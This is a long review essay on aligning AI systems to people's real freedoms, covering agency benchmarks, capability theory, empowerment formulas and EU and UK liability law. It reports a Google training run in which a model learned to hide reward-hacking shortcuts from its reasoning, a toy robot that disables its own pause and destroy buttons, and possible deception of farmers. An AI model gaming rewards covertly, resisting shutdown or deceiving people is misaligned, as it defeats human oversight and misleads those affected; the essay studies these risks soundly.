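- **Correct Misinformation.** The user's message contains one false statement, and the assistant should point it out without being asked.
- **Defer Important Decisions.** The user asks the assistant to make a major life decision, such as whether to quit a job, and the assistant should leave it to the user.
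- **Encourage Learning.** A student wants help in working something out, and the assistant should guide the student without giving the answer away.
- **Maintain Social Boundaries.** The user asks the assistant to be a boyfriend or a financial adviser, for example, and the assistant should decline and explain its limits.

The benchmark has 3,000 tests. Language models write the users' messages, check their quality and score the replies. Each reply starts with ten points and loses some for each fault. In one test, a student asks for help understanding a pattern in some statistics but doesn't want a direct explanation. One model suggested an experiment and asked guiding questions, and scored ten. Another scored zero because it explained the answer outright.

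Sturgeon and colleagues tested 25 models and found low to moderate support for agency, with large differences between developers. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation. A buyer who went by the overall score alone would therefore choose the models most likely to argue with an unusual preference. Sturgeon and colleagues warn against using the benchmark to rank models or treating it as an objective measure of agency.

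The researchers think their results point to a tension with how developers train models to follow instructions. The tension is clearest when a user demands a decision. These tests include reasons why the assistant should decide, such as the user's stress, because models nearly always declined without them. An obedient assistant would choose for the user and lose points. In the learning tests, by contrast, the student has asked for guidance without the answer, so the assistant earns points by following instructions.

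It's debatable whether an assistant leaves the user freer by refusing to decide for her. She can already make the decision herself, and the refusal takes away the option of handing it over. Sturgeon and colleagues reply that today's assistants shouldn't make such important decisions after one brief message. That sounds sensible, but it is a judgment about what's good for her as well as how free she is. They acknowledge that some users will prefer an assistant with a lower score, for example when an experienced user knows her request is vague and just wants a quick attempt.

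The users in these tests are simulated, so no real person's capacities could change. In a separate study, 468 people scored some of the replies. Their scores help check the automatic scoring but don't show whether the behaviours make anyone freer. Sturgeon and colleagues call for randomised trials to find out.

### The same answer, different freedoms

Zhong, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, apply capability theory to the use of AI to find information about sexual and reproductive health. They first work backwards from what people should be able to do, such as choose contraception or seek care without shame, to what a tool would need to provide. They then work forwards from an existing tool to what different people can do with it.

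In the first step, they took eight of Nussbaum's ten capabilities, leaving out play and concern for other species. They matched these capabilities to 369 common questions, sorted into 11 groups, from Bedsider, a birth-control website. "Practical reason", for example, became being able to form and pursue one's own reproductive goals.

They then studied twelve people aged 18 to 62 who used Layla's Got You (an older type of chatbot), ChatGPT-4o mini and Google Search. Tone, the length and format of answers, and the way a tool presented its sources each helped some participants and hindered others, and these effects also depended on people's jobs, gender and experience with AI. For example, a short answer may help one person to act but discourage another from checking its source, even though its accuracy score would be the same for both.

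Twelve participants are enough to show that effects can differ, but too few to show how often they do. Nine of them were women, so anything the study found about men or non-binary people rests on three participants. Zhong and colleagues also recognise that acting on a chatbot's advice can take money, trust and social safety. A woman may therefore understand her options fully and still be unable to get contraception.

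### Should there be a floor?

Some proposals would set a minimum that no AI system may push people below. Schaub (2026) presented work with Kat Roemmich and Kirsten Martin that treats ten core capabilities as the minimum for a dignified life and combines them with existing privacy rules. A report from Cal Poly proposes using metrics drawn from Sen and Nussbaum to measure AI's effects on people.

A more technical proposal is known mainly through a secondary source, You On AI Encyclopedia's *The Capability-Sensitive Framework for AI*, which attributes it to a 2025 article by Saptasomabuddha and colleagues in *AI and Ethics*. According to the entry, the proposal combines a "capability floor", which protects every individual's essential freedoms, with a requirement that people keep realistic ways of pursuing their goals. Two numbers, a Capability-Coverage Ratio and a Life-Plan Alignment Score,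 are meant to measure whether a system meets these conditions. The entry says this demonstrates technical feasibility, but it gives no formula and describes no test on a real system, so that claim needs much better evidence.

A change can also improve a ratio while violating a floor. Suppose fifteen people could never claim alone because they worked during the telephone line's opening hours. The benefits chatbot now lets them do so, but the twelve lose that ability. If the ratio is the share of claimants who can claim alone, it rises by three percentage points, but a floor that protects each individual would rule the change out. The office could satisfy both by keeping the telephone line alongside the chatbot. When no such solution exists, somebody has to decide whether fifteen people's gain can justify twelve people's loss.

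### Who chooses the list, and who can check the result?

In *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning*, Lundgard (2020) separates two choices that researchers on fair AI often treat as one. The *measure* is what to distribute, such as income or accurate predictions, and the *rule* is how to distribute it, such as equally. A developer who aims for equal accuracy has chosen both, perhaps without noticing. The benefits chatbot could be 97% accurate for both blind and sighted people, and some blind people still couldn't use it. A different rule, such as giving the most accurate answers to the worst-off, wouldn't help them either, because accuracy is the wrong measure.

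Lundgard argues that much of this research treats unfairness as a problem of allocating resources. The research is therefore open to the objection that capability theorists make against Rawls, that people with disabilities may need more than an equal share. But Lundgard also asks whether the public can understand and verify a measure, and measures of resources usually meet that standard. Anyone can check a claimant's payment, but checking her freedom requires information about her eyesight, her computer and her niece.

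Some of the AI studies are much easier for outsiders to check than others. Sturgeon and colleagues have published their tests, so anyone can rerun them, but the tests involve no real users. Sharma and colleagues have published the instructions they gave to the rating model, so other companies can apply them to their own assistants. But the users' conversations are private, for good reason, so outsiders can't check whether Claude rated other Claude models too kindly.

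Researchers also choose their lists of freedoms in different ways. The ICECAP-A list came from qualitative research with members of the public. Zhong and colleagues chose from Nussbaum's list, although their framework also allows a new list to be made with community input. Sturgeon and colleagues chose their six behaviours partly because language models could simulate and score them reliably, a practical reason unrelated to how much those behaviours matter. Sharma and colleagues use each user's own values instead of a list, but they then have to rely on a model's guesses about what those values are.

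Lundgard favours letting people choose through a participatory and democratic process. Burchardt's research shows why this can matter. When researchers interviewed disabled people about what makes a life go well, many mentioned "choice and control", which figures on income or employment don't capture. Burchardt made choice and control central to her analysis of capabilities.

Adaptive preferences can still shape a list even when the affected people choose it. Publishing the list and anonymous results would at least let others challenge it. For example, if the office had counted only how many people could get their money, a claimants' group could add the condition "without showing a relative my bank statements" and count again.

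## Should AI be aligned to people's real freedoms?

A developer that can measure, even roughly, what people are free to do can train an AI system to protect or expand that freedom. Freedom would then be the system's *alignment target*, the thing its developer trains or designs it to serve. More common targets are the user's instructions, replies that people prefer, and outputs that a grader approves of.

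Suppose a student asks a chatbot at midnight to write an essay due in the morning. A chatbot that serves her instructions writes it. So does one that serves her preferences, perhaps in her own style so that her teacher won't notice. The choice is harder for a chatbot that serves her freedom, because the finished essay may keep her on the course, but if she gets one every week, she may lose the ability to write her own.

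### Rewarding what a grader can see

A developer can reward an output only for features that a grader can detect, and training can change those features without changing what the developer cares about. Google found an example in a small training run that wasn't part of any product. A penalty for taking shortcuts, such as exploiting a flaw in the grading, accidentally covered the reasoning that the model wrote out before answering. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the case to explain why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

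The figures come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, on an internet forum. Hacking-related words became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

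If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, every 1,000 at the start became 1,260 by the end. The silent ones would have risen from 112 to about 459, while the ones the model mentioned would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. Someone who judged the run by the model's choice of words would have thought it was going well.

In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the model's reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. This is one small run, and it doesn't show that outputs are always a bad target. The penalty was applied to a sign of the shortcuts, and a check that reliably caught the shortcuts themselves might have worked. Outputs are also the right target when an output is wrong no matter who sees it, as with sexual images of children. With most advice, though, a grader sees only signs that an answer will help someone.

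Developers who trained a system on a measure of freedom could have the same trouble. If a company rewarded its chatbot whenever users said they felt in control of their lives, the chatbot could earn the reward by telling them they were in control.

### What preferences leave out

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and three colleagues criticise what they call the "preferentist" approach. It assumes that preferences adequately represent what people value, that being rational means satisfying one's preferences as far as possible, and that AI systems should therefore serve the preferences of one or more people.

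One of their objections is that a preference leaves out the meaning of the value behind it. Suppose two people always order the vegetarian meal, one because she thinks it is wrong to kill animals and the other because it is cheap. An assistant with data only on their choices would treat them alike. It might offer both a discount on steak, even though the first objects to killing animals at any price.

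Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object to putting everything a person values on a single scale. Someone may have no answer to how many evenings with her children a promotion is worth. They argue that this needn't make her irrational, because a rational person doesn't have to act as if she were maximising one number.

Their third objection is that the standard theory of rational choice doesn't settle which preferences are acceptable. A man who consistently prefers his neighbour to be miserable can satisfy all its rules. The theory also can't distinguish a considered preference from one that someone has lowered because her options are poor, or one that a flattering chatbot has encouraged. The study of Claude conversations found that users often approve of replies that may distort their view of reality.

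Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to meet standards that suit their social roles, such as general-purpose assistant, rather than to satisfy preferences. Everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards. For the student, the answer then depends on what the chatbot is for. A tutor shouldn't write her essay, however much she wants it to, but a ghostwriter may write a speech for a busy politician.

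This proposal has a big practical advantage, because professions such as teaching and medicine already have standards, and many of them protect people other than the client. It also doesn't require a company to work out what makes a whole life go well. But a general-purpose assistant can act as both a tutor and something like a therapist, and nobody has settled what standards it should meet in each role. Stakeholders also don't usually negotiate as equals. For example, the twelve claimants who couldn't use the benefits office's chatbot would have been the hardest people to get to a meeting about it.

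Negotiators also need reasons for choosing one standard over another. "A benefits adviser must not leave people unable to claim" is a plausible standard, and its appeal comes from the thought that people should be able to claim. So a theory of freedom might help negotiators write the standards, even if the system never calculates anyone's freedom.

### When does a system benefit someone?

*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) uses Sen's idea of a capability set, the combinations of things a person could do and be, to define when an AI system benefits or wrongs someone. Its version of Sen's formula has a separate symbol for the society the person lives in, including its roads, libraries and social norms.

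They start with a set of basic capabilities, such as Nussbaum's ten, and a minimum level for each. Everyone is entitled to at least one way of living that meets all the minimums. They also consider how well each available life would serve a person's own goals, as she sees them when she is well informed and has thought about them. They don't combine these into a single score, so if one life would be better for her career and another for her family, neither is better overall, and both can be among the best lives open to her.

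London and Heidari then give two conditions that any morally permissible interaction must meet:

- It must leave the person at least one way of living that meets all the minimums, if she had one before.
- For each of the best lives she could have had before, it must leave her a life that is at least as good by her own values.

A system can therefore remove options without wronging anyone, as long as it doesn't remove the ones that matter. London and Heidari also distinguish trivial benefits from meaningful ones. A smart speaker that plays music so its owner doesn't have to find her phone is a trivial benefit for most people. A meaningful benefit improves someone's basic capabilities or lets them live a life they value more. They give the example of an older person in the early stages of cognitive decline who finds it hard to plan meals and keeps buying the same groceries twice. An AI system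 that plans healthy meals within his budget and checks what is in the cupboard could help him keep cooking, and perhaps keep living independently. They call this *assistance*. They add that once he relies on the system, its faults become much more dangerous to him.

In the benefits office, the nine claimants who now need a relative's help probably still have a life that meets the minimums, because they get their money. Whether the office meets the other condition depends on what each claimant values. The best life open to a claimant may be worse than before if she values managing her own affairs above nearly everything, but a claimant who was always going to ask her niece may have lost nothing she values. The theory gives a sensible answer for each claimant, but the office can't get that answer from its records.

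### The same device, five wrongs

London and Heidari also describe five ways of wronging someone. Several of their examples involve a device that monitors an older woman at home. Suppose her son buys it.

- *Unjustified paternalism*: he wants her to be safe, but she cares more about her privacy.
- *Coercion*: he threatens to stop helping her unless she uses it.
- *Deception*: he hides how much it records.
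- *Exploitation*: someone uses her for their own material gain, as the maker might by profiting unfairly from her data.
- *Domination*: someone has so much power over her that she does what he wants, however it fits with her own goals.

The device could work perfectly in all five cases, and testing it alone might reveal nothing wrong. If she had chosen it herself after a fall, it could be a good example of assistance.

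London and Heidari think paternalism isn't always wrong. Suppose a man on an underground platform is so absorbed in conversation with a friend that he steps onto a train going the wrong way, and she drags him off. She knows where he wants to go, he is missing a fact, she has no time to explain, and a pull on the arm is a small burden compared with the mistake. London and Heidari think paternalism is acceptable only when all four conditions hold, which is rare. They generally don't want developers to build paternalistic systems, but they accept some, such as software that people install on their own computers to stop themselves sending messages when drunk.

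The account treats a person's values as fixed, so it is hard to apply to a chatbot that slowly changes them. The condition about a person's best lives also seems too strict if taken literally. Suppose an assistant helps one applicant write a better letter, and she gets the only job that would have let another applicant live as he hoped. The assistant has worsened his best available life, but hardly anyone would say it wronged him.

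London and Heidari offer their formulas as a shared vocabulary for ethicists and engineers, and say they don't currently intend anyone to automate compliance with them. But a developer who wants to train a system to serve freedom needs something a computer can calculate.

### How much depends on what you do?

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of this kind, called *empowerment*. It is the greatest amount of influence that someone's actions could have on what follows:

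empowerment = max I(A; S′)

Here *A* is the person's action and *S′* is the state of the world afterwards. *I* is their mutual information, which is how much we learn about the state by finding out what she did. "Max" is the highest value of *I* over all the ways she might choose her actions. The result is in bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of outcomes she can choose between.

Suppose a woman stands in front of four doors, each leading to a different room. If we know which door she took, we know where she is, so her empowerment is 2 bits, enough to distinguish four rooms. If all four doors lead to the same room, it is 0. It is also 0 if a guard puts her in a random room whichever door she opens, because her choice doesn't affect which of the four rooms she ends up in.

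An assistant can try to increase someone's empowerment without knowing what she wants. This makes the measure attractive to people who doubt that an AI system can reliably infer anyone's goals. Like Sen's theory, the measure also gives weight to options a person never uses.

But empowerment weighs all differences between outcomes equally. A lamp with 1,024 shades gives its owner 10 bits of empowerment, while the choice of whether to have a life-saving operation gives her only one. Empowerment also measures what a perfect chooser could do, so someone who panics in front of the four doors has as much of it as someone who doesn't.

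### Counting the goals a person could reach

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) try to fix some of these problems with a measure closer to Sen's idea. They imagine a robot that doesn't know what people want and doesn't try to find out. It has a list of goals that people might have and a model of how people would behave if they had each one. It tries to keep as many of these goals as possible within everyone's reach.

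The calculation starts with *C*, the chance that a person would attain a particular goal if she had it. *C* is 1 if she has already attained the goal and 0 if she can't reach it, and delays reduce *C*. It depends on how she would really behave, including her mistakes.

Her individual power combines the chances for all her possible goals:

I = log₂ Σ C²

The robot squares each chance, adds up the squares and takes the logarithm of the sum. Squaring gives more weight to goals she can reach reliably. Heitzig and Potham derive from their assumptions that the exponent must be greater than 1 and argue separately that 2 is a natural choice.

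| Goals within reach | Sum of C² | Power |
|---|---|---|
| One, for certain | 1 | 0 bits |
| Four, each with a chance of 0.5 | 4 × 0.25 = 1 | 0 bits |
| Two, for certain | 2 | 1 bit |
| Four, for certain | 4 | 2 bits |

By this measure, a person with a 50% chance of reaching each of four goals has no more power than someone who is certain to reach one goal and can't reach any others. That may seem to underrate the first person's power. If the measure didn't square the chances, her four chances would add up to 2, and she would have 1 bit of power.

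The next step combines the power of different people:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum is over people, and the number *ξ* (the Greek letter xi) sets how strongly the formula favours those with little power. These are some results for two people when *ξ* is 1:

| Individual power | Sum | P |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bits and 2 bits | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 bits and 0 bits | 0.0625 + 1 = 1.0625 | about −0.09 |
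| 100 bits and 0 bits | just over 1 | just under 0 |

The first two rows both total 4 bits, but the equal split scores much higher. The last row shows that no amount of power for one person can make up for leaving the other with nothing to choose. With *ξ* at 3, taking one person from 1 bit to 0 would outweigh any gain to seven others who started with 1 bit each. Heitzig and Potham accept that this may look extreme, but think a belief in minimal individual rights could justify it.

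But the formula doesn't protect people from losing what they already have. In one version of the benefits office, the chatbot lets fifteen people claim alone for the first time, while the original twelve lose that ability. If being able to claim alone gives a person 1 bit, everyone else has 0, and *ξ* is 1, the sum for these 27 people falls from 21 to 19.5, so *P* rises and the robot would favour the chatbot. The same is true for any value of *ξ*, because the formula, unlike a floor for each claimant, depends on how many people have little power and not on who they are.

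*P* also falls whenever the population grows, because each extra person adds something to the sum. This doesn't matter for a fixed group, but it would be a strange property to build into a robot whose decisions affected how many children people had. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of this kind when robots act on a very large scale.

The last step combines *P* across time and possible futures, favouring futures in which power is steady and predictable. The robot usually picks actions that score well on this long-term measure, but not always the highest-scoring one. Heitzig and Potham designed it this way because their measure will almost certainly miss something important about power, which a robot that maximised the score might sacrifice.

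Heitzig and Potham consider it an advantage that their robot needs no list of fundamental capabilities, which London and Heidari's account requires and which is hard to compile. But the robot still needs a list of possible goals, and somebody has to decide how finely to divide them. If the list has a thousand goals about lamp colours and one about health, the lamp goals will dominate the sum. Heitzig and Potham recognise this danger and suggest treating every possible state of the world as a goal. The designer then no longer has to choose the goals, but still has to choose which states the robot's model distinguishes.

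### What would such a robot do?

Heitzig and Potham work out how the robot would behave in several very simple situations. Some of the results are appealing.

A robot that maximised Klyubin's empowerment would offer people as many options as it could. This robot would offer fewer, because people choose badly from long menus. Suppose a person picks the option she wants about 60% of the time from a menu of six, but only 28% of the time from a menu of twenty. About six options is then best for her, giving her about 1.1 bits of power, compared with about 0.7 bits from twenty.

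The robot also asks people to confirm their orders. Suppose a person makes a mistake one time in ten, and each step of delay reduces the value of reaching her goal by 1%. If the robot obeys at once, *C* is about 0.89. If it asks for confirmation once, *C* rises to 0.96. A second request lowers *C* slightly, partly because she may make a mistake while confirming a correct order. So the robot asks once and then obeys. It also makes binding promises when it can, because people plan better if they know what it will do.

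The results about switching the robot off are less reassuring. Heitzig and Potham imagine one button that pauses the robot and another that destroys it, and let the robot disable either. In most cases it keeps the pause button working and disables the destroy button. People have more power with the robot's help, so destroying it would reduce their power permanently, while pausing it would take away its help only temporarily.

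The robot may disable even the pause button. In one of their calculations, a person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it. The robot leaves the pause button working only if the chance that she will press it at any given moment is below about 1 in 11. Otherwise, it disables both buttons. The more useful the robot estimates itself to be, the lower this threshold is. People would probably want to pause a robot often when they had stopped trusting it, which is when this robot would disable the button.

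Heitzig and Potham also suspect, but haven't proved, that the robot would sometimes give people false beliefs about one another. Suppose two farmers would each save water if they expected the other to, but each expects the other to waste it. The robot could tell each farmer that the other had already agreed to cut back. Both might then save water and be able to reach more of their goals next summer. London and Heidari would call this deception, at least if it led the farmers to make the choice that served the robot's goal instead of the one they would have made with the facts. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for such false beliefs, but say it isn't clear whether the behaviour is undesirable, because the robot would mislead people only when doing so increased their power overall.

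Dependence is another risk, as with the student who gets an essay every week. One proposal is to make the robot plan as if it might break down at any time, which would give it an incentive to leave people able to manage without it.

All of these results come from toy models, most with one person and a few possible actions. They show what the formulas imply if the robot's world model is accurate. Heitzig and Potham haven't yet tested the approach with real people, and they call for independent researchers to attack it, including the parts that would have to predict human behaviour.

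### Helping one person at another's expense

A system can also serve one person's freedom by reducing someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, give the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the best meeting rooms, which makes it harder for her colleagues to organise their own work. The assistant needn't intend this or even know about it.

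They studied the problem in small simulated worlds, each a grid of 25 squares with walls and boxes. A simulated user and bystander each tried to reach a target square, and got a new target whenever they succeeded. An assistant moved boxes to help the user. The researchers trained some assistants to increase the user's empowerment, using a variant of Klyubin's measure that covered the next three moves. They trained others to work out the user's target and help the user reach it. Neither kind of assistant was rewarded for helping the bystander.

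Yang and colleagues say that an assistant *disempowers* the bystander if her actions have less influence on what follows than they would with an assistant that acted at random. This is a different sense from the one in the study of Claude conversations, which concerned people's beliefs, values and actions. The researchers generated 100 layouts for each level of the assistant's abilities, and these are the shares in which it disempowered the bystander:

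| What the assistant could do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained on the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The choice of target made no significant difference when the assistant could move only adjacent boxes. The difference was large when it could do more, and largest when it could freeze the bystander for three turns. The assistants that served an inferred goal repeatedly froze the bystander when she tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues think these assistants treated her movements as noise that got in the user's way. The assistants that served the user's empowerment already modeled her as moving at random, so they had less reason to stop her.

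This is modest evidence for aligning AI to people's freedom, since the assistants trained on empowerment did less damage to a bystander they had no reason to protect. But they still disempowered her in more than a quarter of the layouts. In one, an assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's target, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the target for the rest of the episode.

The figures also depend on the baseline. In some layouts the bystander began trapped in a corner, and the assistant left her there because the user never needed that part of the grid. This counts as disempowerment because the baseline is an assistant that moves boxes at random, which would sometimes have let her out. If the baseline were no assistant, she would have lost nothing, unless she could have got out by herself.

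An obvious remedy is to add the bystander's empowerment to the user's, which the researchers tried with equal weights. They tested this joint objective in 106 layouts where an assistant that served only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander. It increased her empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer targets. Someone has to choose the weights, and Yang and colleagues don't think there is a correct answer about whom to put first. Heitzig and Potham's formula gives more weight to whoever has less power, which is also a moral choice, but a more defensible one than ignoring the bystander.

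These simulated people always planned the shortest route and never changed their behaviour in response to the assistant. A real colleague who could never get a meeting room would complain, or start booking rooms a month ahead. The experiments show that the problem can arise without malice, but the percentages don't measure how often it happens in offices.

### Freedom as a limit

Developers could keep aligning AI to instructions or preferences and use freedom only as a limit. Heitzig and Potham describe a version in which a robot learns what its user wants and helps her get it, but rules out any action it expects to reduce people's combined power in the long run. London and Heidari's two conditions have a similar form, since they rule out some interactions and leave a system a good deal of room to serve a person's own goals.

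Learning a person's goals has some clear advantages. When someone asks for a train ticket to Leeds, an assistant that has learned her habits can find her a quiet seat on the early train. A robot that deliberately ignores her goals would have to ask about the seat every time. Heitzig and Potham hope such a robot would still be useful enough, but they also suggest a compromise in which it gradually gives more weight to the goals a person seems to have.

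A limit also makes errors in the measure less dangerous. A system that maximizes a score will tend to find the cases where the score is wrong, as the model in Google's training run in effect did. It has less reason to look for those cases if it only has to avoid large losses. The farmers' assistant would also have less reason to lie, because it wouldn't have to increase the farmers' power at every opportunity.

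But a strict limit could still cause trouble, because people often give up options for good reasons, for example when they have children or sign a long lease. Suppose a man asks an assistant to sell his house so that he can enter a monastery. He will have far fewer options afterwards, but if the assistant refused for that reason, it would be overruling his choice to protect his freedom. London and Heidari avoid this by applying their conditions to the options someone has before choosing. The assistant shouldn't take away his option to enter the monastery or to keep the house, but once he has decided, it doesn't wrong him by helping.

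Heitzig and Potham mention that sometimes every available action will reduce people's power, so a robot under a strict limit would have no permissible action. It also matters whether the limit applies to the total or to each person. A limit on the total would have let the office harm the twelve claimants. A limit that forbade any loss to anyone would stop an assistant from helping with a job application, because someone else might have got the job.

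A limit also doesn't solve the problem of the two buttons. If people have more power with the robot than without it, then letting them destroy it reduces their power, and a strict limit would forbid the robot from letting them. Developers would have to leave shutdown out of the calculation, so that the robot allowed it whatever consequences it predicted. People could then switch off a useful robot by mistake, but they shouldn't have to rely on the robot's estimate of its own usefulness when they suspect that it has gone wrong.

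Freedom is therefore probably best used as a limit on serious losses that are hard to reverse, such as losing the ability to earn a living. Within that limit, the user's instructions and the standards of the system's role can determine what the system does. The student's tutor would decline to write the essay because that isn't a tutor's job, without needing to calculate her power in bits. This arrangement is also untested. Experiments so far have used simulated agents on a grid, and the arguments for the arrangement would look weaker if a goal-agnostic assistant served real people well.

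An alignment target can also guide only what the system itself does. A chatbot designed to protect claimants' freedom might detect that a niece was typing for her aunt and offer the aunt a phone number, but this would help her only if the office still had someone to answer.

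## If harm arises in the interaction, who answers for it?

The benefits office might argue that it shouldn't have to pay for someone to answer the telephone. Its chatbot is 97% accurate, and most claimants manage with it. The office could say that if twelve people can't, the trouble comes from the combination of the chatbot and those twelve.

Responsibility for a harm doesn't have to be divided in the same way as causation, and courts often don't divide it that way. The main worry about calling harm interactional is that people will blame both parties, one of whom is often an ill or inexperienced user. Someone might even conclude from the study of 499 incidents that ordinary users should be more careful, although most of the failures in use in that study were malicious.

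### Taking the victim as you find them

In *Smith v Leech Brain*, an English case from 1962, a splash of molten metal burnt a factory worker's lip because his employer hadn't protected him properly. Most people would have recovered quickly, but the tissue in his lip was already prone to cancer. The burn set off a tumour, and he died three years later. The court held the employer liable for his death, not just the burn.

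A wrongdoer must take the victim as they find them. Lawyers call this the "eggshell skull" rule, after an imaginary person whose skull is so thin that a light blow kills him. The burn and the worker's condition were both necessary for his death, but the employer alone had to answer for it. A court may still award less if the victim's condition would probably have shortened his life anyway.

The rule can even cover a victim's own decisions. In 1975 the English Court of Appeal upheld the manslaughter conviction of a man who had stabbed a Jehovah's Witness. She then refused a blood transfusion that would probably have saved her, but the court did not accept her religious refusal as a defence.

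But the rule applies only if someone has done something wrong. A man who gently brushes past a stranger in a queue and breaks her unusually brittle arm hasn't been careless, so he normally owes her nothing.

A Californian with bipolar disorder is suing OpenAI, Law360 reports in *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. He alleges that he shared his delusions with ChatGPT and that, because it lacked safeguards, it deepened them and encouraged him to attempt suicide. If a court agrees that the safeguards were inadequate, the rule will make it hard for OpenAI to pay less just because most users don't have bipolar disorder. But the court can't use the rule to decide whether the safeguards were inadequate.

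Courts are also more cautious about purely psychological injuries. Many ask whether a person of ordinary resilience would have suffered, unless the defendant knew that the victim was vulnerable. If a user tells a chatbot about his delusions, it isn't clear whether the company counts as knowing about them.

### The duty to accommodate

Disability law can require an organisation to act before anyone gets hurt. In the United States, employers and public facilities generally have to make "reasonable accommodation" for disabled people, such as ramps, sign-language interpreters or flexible working hours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that failing to do so usually counts as discrimination, not as a failure to compensate someone for a defect. The duty ends where the burden on the organisation becomes "undue".

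*How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness* (Binns and Kirkham, 2021) applies the British version to AI. The Equality Act 2010 requires "reasonable adjustments" for disabled people. It also prohibits *indirect discrimination*, in which a rule that applies to everyone puts a protected group at a disadvantage. Someone who complains of indirect discrimination doesn't have to explain why the rule has this effect, which helps when the rule is inside a model nobody fully understands. An organisation can defend its rule by showing that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, but it can't use a contract to escape the Act.

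In Britain, claimants whose poor sight amounts to a disability could ask the benefits office to bring back the telephone line as a reasonable adjustment, and the office couldn't charge them for it. Claimants who have simply never used a computer have no such right. If most of them are old, they might have a claim for indirect age discrimination.

What counts as reasonable can be hard to settle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses whether a restaurant does enough if wheelchair users can get in only through the service entrance. This arrangement is cheap and gets them to a table, but it may treat them as second-class customers. Expecting a claimant to go through her niece raises the same problem.

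Enforcement is weak too. Binns and Kirkham note that individuals usually have to bring cases themselves and risk the costs. A claimant who has stopped expecting to manage her own affairs is unlikely to bring one.

### What the EU's AI Act bans

Two of the bans in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act concern the interaction between a system and a person. One covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and the other covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Since 2 February 2025, both have applied to companies that supply such systems and organisations that use them. Fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

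A regulator usually can't establish a breach of these bans from an output alone, because the system must materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The same sales pitch could be lawful when most adults see it and unlawful when a system uses it to exploit people with dementia. The distortion can be the system's objective or its effect, so a company can't always defend itself by saying it meant well.

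The ban on exploiting vulnerability resembles the eggshell skull rule, because a company can't defend itself by showing that most people would have been unaffected. But a chatbot that agrees with everybody, including a man with delusions, is a difficult case, because its maker could say that it treats him like any other user and doesn't exploit his illness. The Act's preamble also gives companies some protection, since an intention to distort behaviour can't be presumed if the distortion comes from outside factors that the company couldn't reasonably foresee or control.

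### When is software defective?

Breaking the AI Act's bans leads to fines, not compensation for victims. People in the EU can seek compensation under a new Product Liability Directive, which the European Parliament and Council adopted as *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 set that date, replacing "after 9 December" in the original text. The old directive covers only products from before 9 December, so the original wording would have left products launched on that day under neither directive.

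The new directive defines software as a product. DataGuidance, a legal information service, notes that the directive's preamble also treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers.

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The victim doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including:

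- the product's design and instructions
- its reasonably foreseeable use
- the effect of any ability to go on learning after release
- the specific needs of the group of users it is intended for

So the defect belongs to the product, but a court can't identify it without considering who will use the product and how.

The directive's treatment of misuse changed during negotiations. The European Commission's proposal, which EU Monitor reproduces in *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* (2022), would have required courts to consider "reasonably foreseeable use and misuse". The final article mentions only use. This probably matters less than it seems, because the preamble still includes misuse that isn't unreasonable in the circumstances, such as the foreseeable behaviour of children.

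Suppose a hacker exploits a defect in a household robot and injures its owner. Under the directive, the manufacturer can't reduce what it owes her by blaming the hacker, but a court may reduce or refuse her compensation if she was also at fault. A company can therefore still argue that the injured person was to blame, which is what worries critics of the interactional view, though it can't use its terms of service to exclude liability to her.

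Victims normally have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, which could be nearly impossible with a complicated AI system. If proof is excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume it. The company can then try to rebut the presumption.

### Does a lost freedom count as damage?

The European Parliament and Council limited compensation to three kinds of damage:

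- death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it exclusively for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes

The nine claimants who depend on a relative have suffered none of these. Neither have the three who lost their benefits, because money that never arrives isn't damaged property. According to the preamble, purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination don't by themselves give anyone a claim under the directive.

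A lost freedom can still count if it results from a harm on the list. If a defective care robot breaks a woman's hip and she can no longer go out alone, a court may compensate her for the lost freedom as well as the injury, provided national law allows it.

The AI Act's ban on manipulation comes closer to protecting freedom itself. A system breaches it only if it appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, which is a loss of freedom in an ordinary sense. But the ban also requires actual or likely significant harm, and the preamble mentions health and financial interests in particular. If a chatbot manipulated a young woman into giving up university, a regulator might count her lost earnings as the harm. The benefits chatbot doesn't manipulate anyone, so the ban doesn't help the twelve.

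Equality law protects them better, at least those with a disability. A claimant who can't use a public service doesn't have to show injury or financial loss, because being shut out can itself be the basis of her complaint. But she must belong to a protected group, so this is not a general right to keep one's capabilities.

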